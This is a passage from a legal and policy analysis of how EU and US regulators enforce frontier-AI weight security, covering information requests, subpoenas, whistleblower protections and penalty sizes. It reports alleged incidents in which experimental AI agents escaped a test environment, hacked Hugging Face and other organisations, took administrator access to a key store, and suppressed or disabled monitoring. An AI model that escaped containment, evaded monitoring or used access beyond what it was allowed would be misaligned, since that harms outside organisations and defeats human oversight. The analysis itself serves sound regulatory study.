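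None of these provisions expressly allows officials to enter the buildings where developers keep their weights. Article 92 refers to access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools", which suggests connecting to a system rather than entering a data centre. A law firm's note on Mondaq describes interviews and inspections of premises under Article 75a, but these concern AI systems that the Office supervises under Article 75(1). One such system might be ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models. Officials inspecting it at an office in Europe might find evidence about weight security, but the power doesn't appear to cover general inspections of model security under Article 55.

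EU officials also can't enter a data centre in the United States without permission. To check its locks, guards and visitor records, the Office would have to rely on documents, other people's audits or an invitation from the developer.

### Protecting the developer's secrets

The Commission and any outside experts it appoints must keep the business secrets they receive confidential. The Commission must consider an expert's security arrangements before the appointment and may dismiss an expert who fails to maintain them.

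Other companies' advisers may still see some of this material if the Commission opens proceedings. A developer facing a fine can have a few named outside lawyers and technical experts read the unredacted case file. If the Commission used Google's description of its access controls as a comparison in a case against Meta, for example, Meta's outside advisers could read it but couldn't show it to Meta. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document when the likely harm from disclosure outweighs the document's importance to the defence.

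The Commission may ask a developer to mark the secrets in a document and explain each redaction. If the developer doesn't do so on time, the Commission may assume that the document contains no secrets, which could expose details of the developer's defences.

These rules limit who may read a document, but a foreign intelligence service might try to steal it from the Commission's computers. The regulation requires developers to deliver documents electronically unless that is impossible or extremely difficult. A developer that wanted officials to read its network plans only on its own premises would presumably need the Commission to agree.

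### The requests of August 2026

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, announced the first requests in an interview for Euractiv's article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She said the Commission wanted to make sure developers had good cybersecurity and physical protection for their models. The main question was how developers reduce the risks "to prevent humans or AI from stealing the model" (translated from French).

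The Office also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, how they respond to outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor the use of models after release. Separate requests concerned copyright and training data.

Reports disagree about when the AI Office sent its first requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while the Mondaq note gives 29 August. Euractiv published its interview on 26 August and said the Commission had acted that week, which fits Mätzler's date and rules out 29 August.

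Reports also differ on how many companies received requests. Euractiv and Mondaq report that more than 30 received questions about copyright. But TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Virkkunen said in October that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received the security requests and about 20 had received the copyright ones. The Swiss news site cash.ch reports that the Commission confirmed sending requests to more than 30 companies in all. The total was therefore probably slightly over 30, with about ten companies receiving questions about security. Euractiv's figure could also be right if those ten received copyright questions as well. This is consistent with Mätzler's account, which says that developers of models with systemic risk received "additional questions" on Article 55.

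### Whether a "simple" request binds

Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for giving a false answer. The company must answer a request made by formal decision. The Mondaq note describes the same distinction for AI systems under Article 75(1), and a developer could conclude from this that it may ignore a simple request about its model.

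Article 91 of the AI Act covers models. Its 2024 wording says that the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that in June 2026 Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that answering would become "mandatory" in August.

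Euractiv also describes a legal duty to answer, but adds that if a company doesn't, the Commission can send a second request, after which the company risks a fine. A developer that ignored the first request would probably get another chance. It would have less reason to expect a second chance after giving a false answer, because the Commission must warn in each request of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

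### What the Commission did with the answers

In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, which she did not name, were among the recipients, TVN24 reported. She said the Office had sent guidance on external evaluation with the requests because advanced models were becoming harder to assess. Asked about companies' warnings about AI, she said some might be marketing, but a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market, according to cash.ch.

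It's unclear whether Google, Meta and Mistral received the security questions. None immediately answered when Euractiv asked. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission hadn't written to every provider because it already had a close dialogue with some, but in November she spoke of a request to all the main AI companies.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Constantin's summary of that report in *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), both companies had given the Office documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. These were probably the August requests, since Virkkunen described the same topics in a speech on 14 October.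 "Investigating" may overstate what had happened, because Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted that the Commission had only asked for information and had not found that either company broke the law.

In Lisbon on 9 November, Virkkunen said that all the companies had replied to the August requests and that the Office was analysing their answers, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. On 6 November, the Office had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which happened in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed afterwards. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked a full picture. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that requests always come first and that the Commission could also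 open investigations. This suggests that it had not yet opened formal proceedings.

The Commission sent more requests on 2 December, but these were about apps that create fake nude images and were made under a different law, the Digital Services Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). As of that date, the Commission had not announced that it had evaluated a model, ordered any measures or imposed a fine over weight security.

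### Models that are still in testing

The AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, although it does cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore object that the Act doesn't cover what happened in their tests. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market.

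The dispute matters for weight security because a developer's newest model may be its most valuable, and thieves could take it before release. If the exclusion covers how a developer stores a model during development, Article 55 might not protect those weights. The official's argument would help more if a model copied itself onto a server in Europe than if a foreign spy took the file and never used it in the EU.

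Signatories to the Code have committed to measures to protect unreleased weights, so the Office can ask whether they are following them. Meta has made no such commitment to the EU, but the Office could ask whether it keeps unreleased weights on the same systems as the weights of a model already on the European market. A weakness in those systems would threaten both, and Article 55 clearly covers the released model as long as Meta hasn't made that model's weights public.

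### Staff, advisers and informants

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, according to Pisonero Hernández. Over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That should be enough people to carefully read the answers about ten developers give to security questions. Testing all ten developers' networks would be much harder, especially as the unit also handles other risks. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, provides support, and Mätzler reports that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with model testing.

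The Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The European Commission lists providers' cybersecurity among their fields, and the members include Miles Brundage, whose proposals for AI audits appear earlier. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, one third of the members can ask the Commission to send a developer a request for information, though the Office may refuse. If the panel has all 60 members, 20 of them could therefore ask for a developer to be questioned about its weights. An alert about a systemic risk requires a simple majority.

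Panel members may also carry out evaluations, but the people who know the models best have often worked with the companies that develop them. Marius Hobbhahn, another member, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI. The Commission must consider any contracts between an expert and any provider over at least the previous 12 months. To evaluate weight security, it could hire penetration testers instead of using panel members, because the regulation allows it to find experts through an open call or a procurement procedure.

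People outside the Office can report problems through a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for downstream providers, the businesses that build products on someone else's model. Article 89(2) gives downstream providers the right to complain that a developer has broken the Act. They can see poor documentation or an unexplained outage, but rarely see where the developer stores its weights.

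Employees are much more likely to know about weaknesses in weight security. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report violations, but it's doubtful that these would help much if a company fired an engineer in San Francisco. California protects people who report to its own Attorney General, but that protection doesn't clearly cover reports to the Office. The employees who know the most about the weights may therefore be especially reluctant to report problems to the Office.

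### Are written answers worth more than a framework?

Supporters of a cooperative approach can argue that a regulator learns more when developers don't treat every question as the start of a prosecution. An engineer might mention in an informal meeting that an old backup system is hard to monitor, whereas the company's lawyers might answer a formal request by describing only the systems the Office had asked about. Cooperation also suits a small regulator with no clear right to enter a data centre, because a developer can invite officials in. Mätzler writes that supervision before August was very cooperative, and Virkkunen's remark about close dialogue suggests that such dialogue spared some developers a formal request.

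OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient. Virkkunen also said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that companies sometimes seemed not to know what their own agents were doing. A developer that doesn't know what its agents are doing can't give the Office a complete account, even if it wants to, and neither can one that hasn't noticed a theft of its weights.

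A formal answer is still the developer's own account of its security, but it can be better evidence than a public framework because the Office chooses the questions and the Commission can punish false answers. The wording of Article 91, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, is broad enough to cover existing records as well as new explanations. The Office can also put the same question to ten developers and compare the replies. If nine list backups and copies held by cloud providers and the tenth lists only its main servers, the Office can ask the tenth about backups and cloud copies.

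How useful the answers are will depend largely on whether the Office asks for descriptions or records. To check a two-person rule, the Office could ask for the export log from the three months before its request, choose 20 entries and demand both approvals for each. If some approvals were missing, or the log looked incomplete, the Office could reasonably call the information insufficient and send an expert to try exporting a dummy file without a second person's approval.

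## How US states investigate and sue

None of the three state laws on frontier AI lets officials test a developer's systems, as the AI Office can. State officials rely on developers' filings, subpoenas and employees who come forward, and they can sue if these don't reveal enough. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over AI agents that attacked outside organisations. The case mainly concerns how OpenAI contained its agents, but a state would probably use similar tools against a developer that failed to protect its weights.

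### Who can act and what they can see

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The act includes no right to inspect a developer's systems, but a general California law lets the attorney general subpoena documents and witnesses and send written questions during an investigation. If a company refuses, a court can order it to comply. For example, an attorney general who doubted that a developer was keeping its promise of two-person approval could demand the approval records before suing.

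Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and large developers must also regularly send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

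In New York, the new office that registers developers will be part of the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The attorney general brings the lawsuits and can already subpoena companies suspected of repeated or persistent fraud or illegality. New York law defines "repeated" to include conduct that affects more than one person, so a single misleading framework might qualify.

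In Illinois, too, the attorney general brings the lawsuits. From 2028, yearly audit reports will give Illinois officials more to follow up. For example, if an auditor states that it didn't examine two of the sites that store weights, an official can ask why, whereas a Californian official might never learn that those sites existed.

| State law | Who can sue for penalties | What officials receive without a demand | How they can demand more |
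|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney general | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks | Investigative subpoenas and written questions |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Attorney general | Disclosure statements and incident reports | The attorney general's general subpoena power |
| Illinois SB 315, mostly from 2028 | Attorney general | Registrations and redacted audit reports | Subpoenas in consumer-fraud investigations, if a violation also falls under that law |

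### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees may know about weaknesses that don't appear in these filings. SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, or retaliate against them if they do. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. For example, an engineer who knows that one person can export weights, when the developer's framework requires two, could report a violation without showing that anyone was in danger.

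If a dismissed employee proves that their report contributed to the dismissal, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. If the employee wins, a court can make the developer pay their legal fees. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to those who use it.

The protection doesn't cover contractors, who may run the data centres where a developer keeps its weights. It also excludes employees whose work is unrelated to these risks, but California's general whistleblower law protects those employees when they report a suspected violation to a government agency.

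### The investigation of OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from an isolated testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

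Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He already had some influence over the company through a binding agreement it signed with him when it restructured in 2025. The agreement included security commitments, such as an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. This account comes from *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) in Shopifreaks, an e-commerce newsletter relaying a Politico report, so it is worth checking against the agreement itself. If the agreement contains specific promises about security, the state might be able to enforce them without SB 53.

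Bonta's office then served OpenAI with a subpoena, probably on 30 September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) gives the date only as "yesterday". It went online on the night of 30 September, but it says the investigation began "last month", which makes sense only if Bonta's staff wrote it for 1 October.

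The state was unhappy with what OpenAI provided, which was mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, according to the complaint as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. The AI Office had also found the documents that OpenAI volunteered insufficient. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. It could have good security reasons for some redactions, but a regulator that receives only redacted messages can't judge whether the redactions are justified.

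Bonta could have asked a court to enforce the subpoena. A lawsuit gives the state broader ways to gather evidence, because each side can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony from the other before trial. A judge can restrict who sees sensitive material, which weakens the argument that disclosure would endanger security.

### What California alleges

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he accuses both of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court has ruled on the allegations.

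The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state objects to misleading statements about the safety of OpenAI's testing and to agents' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and failed to follow its internal policies.

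The state also claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. It argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. California Attorney General Bonta's office objected in its announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

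Public nuisance is the less predictable claim. California courts have used it to hold former makers of lead paint liable for contaminated homes, but in 2021 an Orange County judge rejected a similar case against opioid manufacturers. California also has to show harm to the wider public, not just to Hugging Face, so the number of other incidents is important to its case.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). IBTimes UK cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, and without a description of each case, the total is of little use for comparing OpenAI with its competitors, which may count such cases differently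 or not at all.

*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other cases in the complaint, which involve the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. The state also alleges that agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. Stanciuc reports that these included the system where OpenAI stores passwords and keys.

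California asks the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remedy the nuisance. It also seeks the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties. The complaint's title refers only to penalties and court orders, although KPBS describes the state as seeking "monetary damages", which normally compensate a victim for a loss.

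### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

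The first part of this reply has some support, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their AI systems broke into places they shouldn't have, KPBS reports. If every careful developer has such incidents, OpenAI can argue that an escape doesn't prove unusual carelessness. But that argument wouldn't answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its oversight. OpenAI has also admitted that it didn't monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, which is stronger evidence for the state than the escape.

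The improvements made since July may persuade a judge that a broad order is unnecessary, but they don't show whether OpenAI's earlier statements were true when it made them.

### Escaped agents and stolen weights

In his weekly newsletter, Bonta wrote that OpenAI "failed to keep its models secure", as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The Hugging Face attack was a failure of containment, in which agents reached systems they were not supposed to reach, though Bonta's wording could suggest that someone stole the models. An agent can do this while its weights stay on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI can shut down such an agent once it notices, but it couldn't shut down a copy of the weights that a thief was running elsewhere.

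The same controls often help with both problems. Blocking outgoing connections, for example, can stop an agent from attacking another company or sending out a copy of the weights. OpenAI promises in its Frontier Governance Framework to sandbox its models and restrict such connections, so the July attack raises the question of whether it kept those promises. An investigator would need to know which version of the framework was in force then and whether it covered the testing environment.

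The alleged administrator access is more worrying for weight security because someone who controls a store of passwords and keys may be able to read encrypted files or approve their own requests. Whether this exposed the weights depends on which keys were in the store and whether the weights had further protection, such as keys that never leave a secure hardware module. Press accounts of the complaint don't report that agents reached or copied any weights. An investigator could ask OpenAI for a list of the exposed keys, the date it replaced each one, and the export logs for the period between each key's exposure and replacement.

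### Where SB 53 fits in

The complaint's title page cites section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, the first section of the Unfair Competition Law, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance. It doesn't cite SB 53, and press reports describe no separate claim under that act. California could still use SB 53 to support its unfair competition claim, because a business practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it violates another law. Whether it does depends on which violations the state lists as unlawful practices. The state wouldn't need SB 53 to call the agents' intrusions unlawful, since breaking into computers is already illegal.

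If California relies on SB 53, the case could produce the first court ruling on what it means to follow a frontier framework. A judge might have to decide whether a promise to restrict outgoing connections covers experimental models, or how much monitoring a vague promise requires. Once developers know more about how precisely courts read their frameworks, they might promise less in them.

If California doesn't rely on SB 53, the most likely reason is that older laws were easier to use. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state generally has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, while SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law also covers promises in blog posts and interviews. Leaving SB 53 out of the complaint wouldn't mean that OpenAI had followed its framework, and the state could ask to amend the complaint if it found evidence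 of a violation.

SB 53 would probably be more useful than the Unfair Competition Law in a case about weights. The Hugging Face attack had an outside victim who noticed it, and OpenAI had talked publicly about how it tested its models. A developer with poor weight security may have no known victim and may prefer to say nothing about its defences. SB 53 requires the developer to describe them, which the Unfair Competition Law doesn't, so the attorney general has a statement to check before anyone steals the weights.

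The alleged incidents also show how little SB 53 requires developers to report. OpenAI could lose control of its agents 80 times without having to file an incident report with the state, if nobody was hurt and no other reporting ground applied. Deception is one ground that might apply. The Associated Press reports that, according to Bonta, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An investigator would have to establish whether the agents deceived OpenAI to do this and whether it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

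California is reportedly seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from OpenAI, which is the penalty the Unfair Competition Law provides. The state therefore didn't appear to have sought any penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026, although that law had been in force for eleven months. Bonta's office had declined to say whether it was investigating the Midas Project's earlier allegation against OpenAI, so it may have an SB 53 investigation that the public doesn't know about.

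### Other states and private groups

Officials elsewhere have also used laws that predate frontier AI. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement's claim that OpenAI "released" the experimental model is misleading, because the agents were in OpenAI's research environment, according to California's complaint. A public demand like this pressures a company but, unlike a subpoena, doesn't by itself require it to answer.

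Florida's Attorney General filed a complaint against OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and under common law, which is law developed through court decisions. The Associated Press counts at least eight states that have sued OpenAI over alleged harm to ChatGPT's users, including children. Those suits don't concern weights, but they show that a state without its own frontier AI law can still sue a developer.

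Private groups can also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy organisations filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They argue that developers can't reliably control their models, and they want a court order rather than money. A private plaintiff must show that it lost money or property because of the practice, which is difficult for a group that has never been hacked. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation may count resources it spent on countering the practice, so the groups have a way to meet this requirement. A similar suit about weights would be harder because outsiders rarely have evidence of poor security.

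### The federal government

An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI labs. The investigation is not an accusation, and it doesn't appear to have led to a case by early December.

The FTC can demand documents, written answers and testimony without first suing. It could ask several developers for the same records on weight security and compare their answers, as the AI Office can. It enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which it has long used against companies that broke promises to protect customers' data. A false public claim about weight security could raise a similar issue, although the FTC would have to show that the claim mattered to consumers. The agency can share confidential material with state law enforcers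 who agree to protect it, so its investigation could help a state that had received only redacted documents.

Other parts of the federal government have tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. In November 2025, Bonta was one of 36 attorneys general who opposed a proposal to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress passed the bill without the proposal. In December, Bonta joined 23 attorneys general in opposing a possible attempt by the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, to override such laws using its own powers, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). That month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task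 force to challenge state AI laws in court.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. The federal government needs an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling to displace one. By early December 2026, none of these appeared to have displaced SB 53 or the New York and Illinois laws, and California's suit against OpenAI was going ahead.

If Congress overrode state laws written specifically for AI but spared laws that apply to every business, California could continue its case against OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. But it could no longer make developers publish how they secure their weights, and the attorney general would have to wait until a company voluntarily made a false claim or a theft was discovered.

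## What a violation can cost a developer

The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover for inadequate weight security, which is 600 million for a developer with a turnover of 20 billion. If the same developer broke a promise about weights in the framework it published under California's SB 53, the state could seek at most $1 million per violation, or about 0.005% of that turnover.

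| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of annual revenue of 20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.005% |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
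| California Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | 0.0000125% |

New York's penalty amounts appear in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), and Latham & Watkins give the same amounts for Illinois. Illinois can also penalize a developer for failing to obtain its yearly audit, according to Greenberg Traurig. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) lists a further New York penalty of $1,000 a day for not filing disclosures, which should be confirmed in the act. California's SB 53 forbids smaller frontier developers to make false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause in the state's text covers only large frontier developers.

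### How high a European fine could go

The €15 million figure sets the maximum fine only for developers with turnover below €500 million, because 3% of €500 million is €15 million. A start-up with turnover of €100 million could therefore face a fine of 15% of its turnover.

Some accounts wrongly give the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models as 7% of revenue. For example, INNOQ's *Article 100* gives a maximum of €30 million or 7% for withholding information. The 7% figure comes from Article 99, which applies it to prohibited practices, as the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII* confirms. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* gives the correct figure for providers of general-purpose models, which is 3%. For a developer with revenue of €20 billion, the mistake would raise the apparent maximum from €600 million to €1.4 billion.

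The 3% limit on fines in the European Commission's *Article 101* applies to withholding information as well as to inadequate security. A developer therefore can't count on a smaller fine if it refuses to answer questions to hide inadequate security.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* interprets "turnover" as that of the whole corporate group. If an AI subsidiary had turnover of €1 billion and its group had €300 billion, the maximum fine would be €9 billion instead of €30 million. The subsidiary could dispute this interpretation because Article 101 mentions only the provider's turnover. Article 101 also uses turnover from the preceding financial year, which helps fast-growing developers. A company that grew from €5 billion to €20 billion in a year might face a maximum fine of €150 million until that year ended.

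The actual fine could be much lower. The Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and the fine must be proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. A developer that lost its weights through a previously unknown software flaw might not have been negligent, but it would be hard to deny negligence after ignoring its own testers' warnings for a year. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

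### When a fine justifies a security upgrade

Suppose a developer could fix its weight security for 50 million. If it cared only about avoiding the fine, the upgrade would be worth paying for when:

*probability of a penalty × size of the fine > cost of the upgrade*

With a fine of 600 million, the probability must exceed 50 ÷ 600, or about 8.3%. Smaller fines require a higher probability.

| Fine the developer expects | Probability above which the upgrade pays |
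|---|---|
| 600 million | 8.3% |
| 300 million | 16.7% |
| 60 million | 83% |
| 1 million | None, because even a certain fine costs less than the upgrade |

Before a developer is penalized, a regulator has to discover the weakness, decide to act and win the case. If the chances of these steps were 20%, 50% and 80%, the probability of a penalty would be 8%, and the developer would save money on average by not improving its security. Thefts of weights are hard to notice, so discovery may well be the least likely step.

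The upgrade may also leave some risk of a fine. If it reduced the probability of a 600 million fine from 12% to 5%, it would save the developer 42 million on average, less than its 50 million cost. But if a regulator catches the violation, the developer will probably have to pay for the upgrade as well as the fine. Delay then saves the 50 million only if the violation goes undetected, which lowers the threshold slightly, from 8.3% to 7.7%.

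Commentators disagree about whether the US penalties are large. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) calls SB 53's $1 million a high ceiling that is likely to encourage compliance, while a commentary in the New York Law Journal (2025) calls the stakes in New York "modest". Both can be right because some duties cost far more to meet than others. If writing and publishing a framework costs $200,000, a 20% chance of a $1 million penalty is enough to make it worthwhile. But the same penalty gives a developer little reason to spend $50 million on the controls it promised.

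Lawmakers had considered larger penalties. The California State Assembly's analysis records that amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million. New York's maximums were originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the current amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even a $30 million penalty would not, on its own, have justified the $50 million upgrade.

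SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have come closer to the European approach. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the caps would have been $100 million and $300 million. At those maximums, the upgrade would have been worth paying for if the probability of a penalty exceeded 50% for a first violation or about 17% for a later one.

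A larger American fine might not improve security, because a developer that found a promised control too expensive could avoid the fine by openly removing the control from its framework.

### Counting violations

Total penalties in the United States depend heavily on what counts as one violation. Suppose a developer promised that two people would approve every export of weights, but engineers made 300 exports with only one approval each time. Under SB 53, a court might treat this as one failure to follow the framework, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or as 300 failures, with a maximum of $300 million.

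New York's higher rate for later violations would raise the second total to $898 million, more than the European maximum for a developer with revenue of 20 billion. But the New York provision is unclear on whether a violation is "subsequent" only if a court has already penalised the developer. If so, all 300 exports might count as first violations. In both states the penalty also depends on severity, so a judge could count every export as a violation and still impose much less than the maximum.

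The same problem affects California's suit against OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law. IBTimes UK and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) both report that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation.

| What the court might count | Number | Total at $2,500 each |
|---|---|---|
| Times OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents | 80 | $200,000 |
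| Agents that allegedly took part in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75 million |
| Consumers misled by OpenAI's statements (hypothetical) | 1 million | $2.5 billion |

The state seeks this penalty from each defendant, so the first total would double to $400,000 if both named OpenAI companies were liable for every incident. Florida's separate suit over ChatGPT seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At that rate, 80 violations would come to only $800,000.

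California courts have sometimes accepted very large counts of violations. In 2022 an appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under the Unfair Competition Law and a related false advertising law, for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted individual marketing communications and set the penalty at $1,250 for each. Judges also consider how serious and deliberate the conduct was and how much the defendant can afford, and the constitution forbids excessive fines. A $2.5 billion penalty is therefore possible in theory but far from likely.

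A case about weights might produce a smaller count. Millions of people use ChatGPT, but few will have read what OpenAI promises about encrypting its weights. If the state counted only people who saw a false claim, the count might be only a few thousand, and 5,000 would mean $12.5 million in penalties. The state could also seek penalties under SB 53 for the same failure, because SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws in place.

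### Costs beyond the fine

A court order could cost a developer more than the penalty. California wants an order that would force OpenAI to monitor its models and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget. The $50 million upgrade, if a court ordered it, would cost a developer 50 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. SB 53's enforcement clause mentions only civil penalties, so the state would probably seek the order under the Unfair Competition Law.

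Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he alleges, the Associated Press reports. In a case about weights, the state might argue that the developer had profited by postponing a security upgrade. Having to give up that profit would remove one of the main financial reasons for delay, but the state would have to prove how much the developer had saved.

In Europe, the Commission can restrict a model's availability in serious cases, according to Mondaq. If a quarter of the developer's 20 billion in revenue came from the EU and depended on one model, taking that model off the market would cost the developer about 13.7 million in revenue a day. After 44 days, the lost revenue would exceed the maximum fine. The lost profit would be smaller, because the developer would no longer pay to run the model for those customers.

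Litigation can also expose facts that a developer would rather keep private. The California Attorney General's complaint made public OpenAI's count of its lost agents and the allegation that agents had compromised the company's own infrastructure. In a case about weights, the public might learn from internal messages that managers had known about a weakness for months. A judge can seal technical details, but the general finding would probably become public.

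Other parties could then use that evidence. Wilson Sonsini explains that New York and Illinois bar private suits for violations of their frontier AI laws. SB 53 does not explicitly bar such suits, but only the Attorney General can recover its civil penalties. A business customer might also have a contract claim if the developer had promised to protect a model built for that customer.

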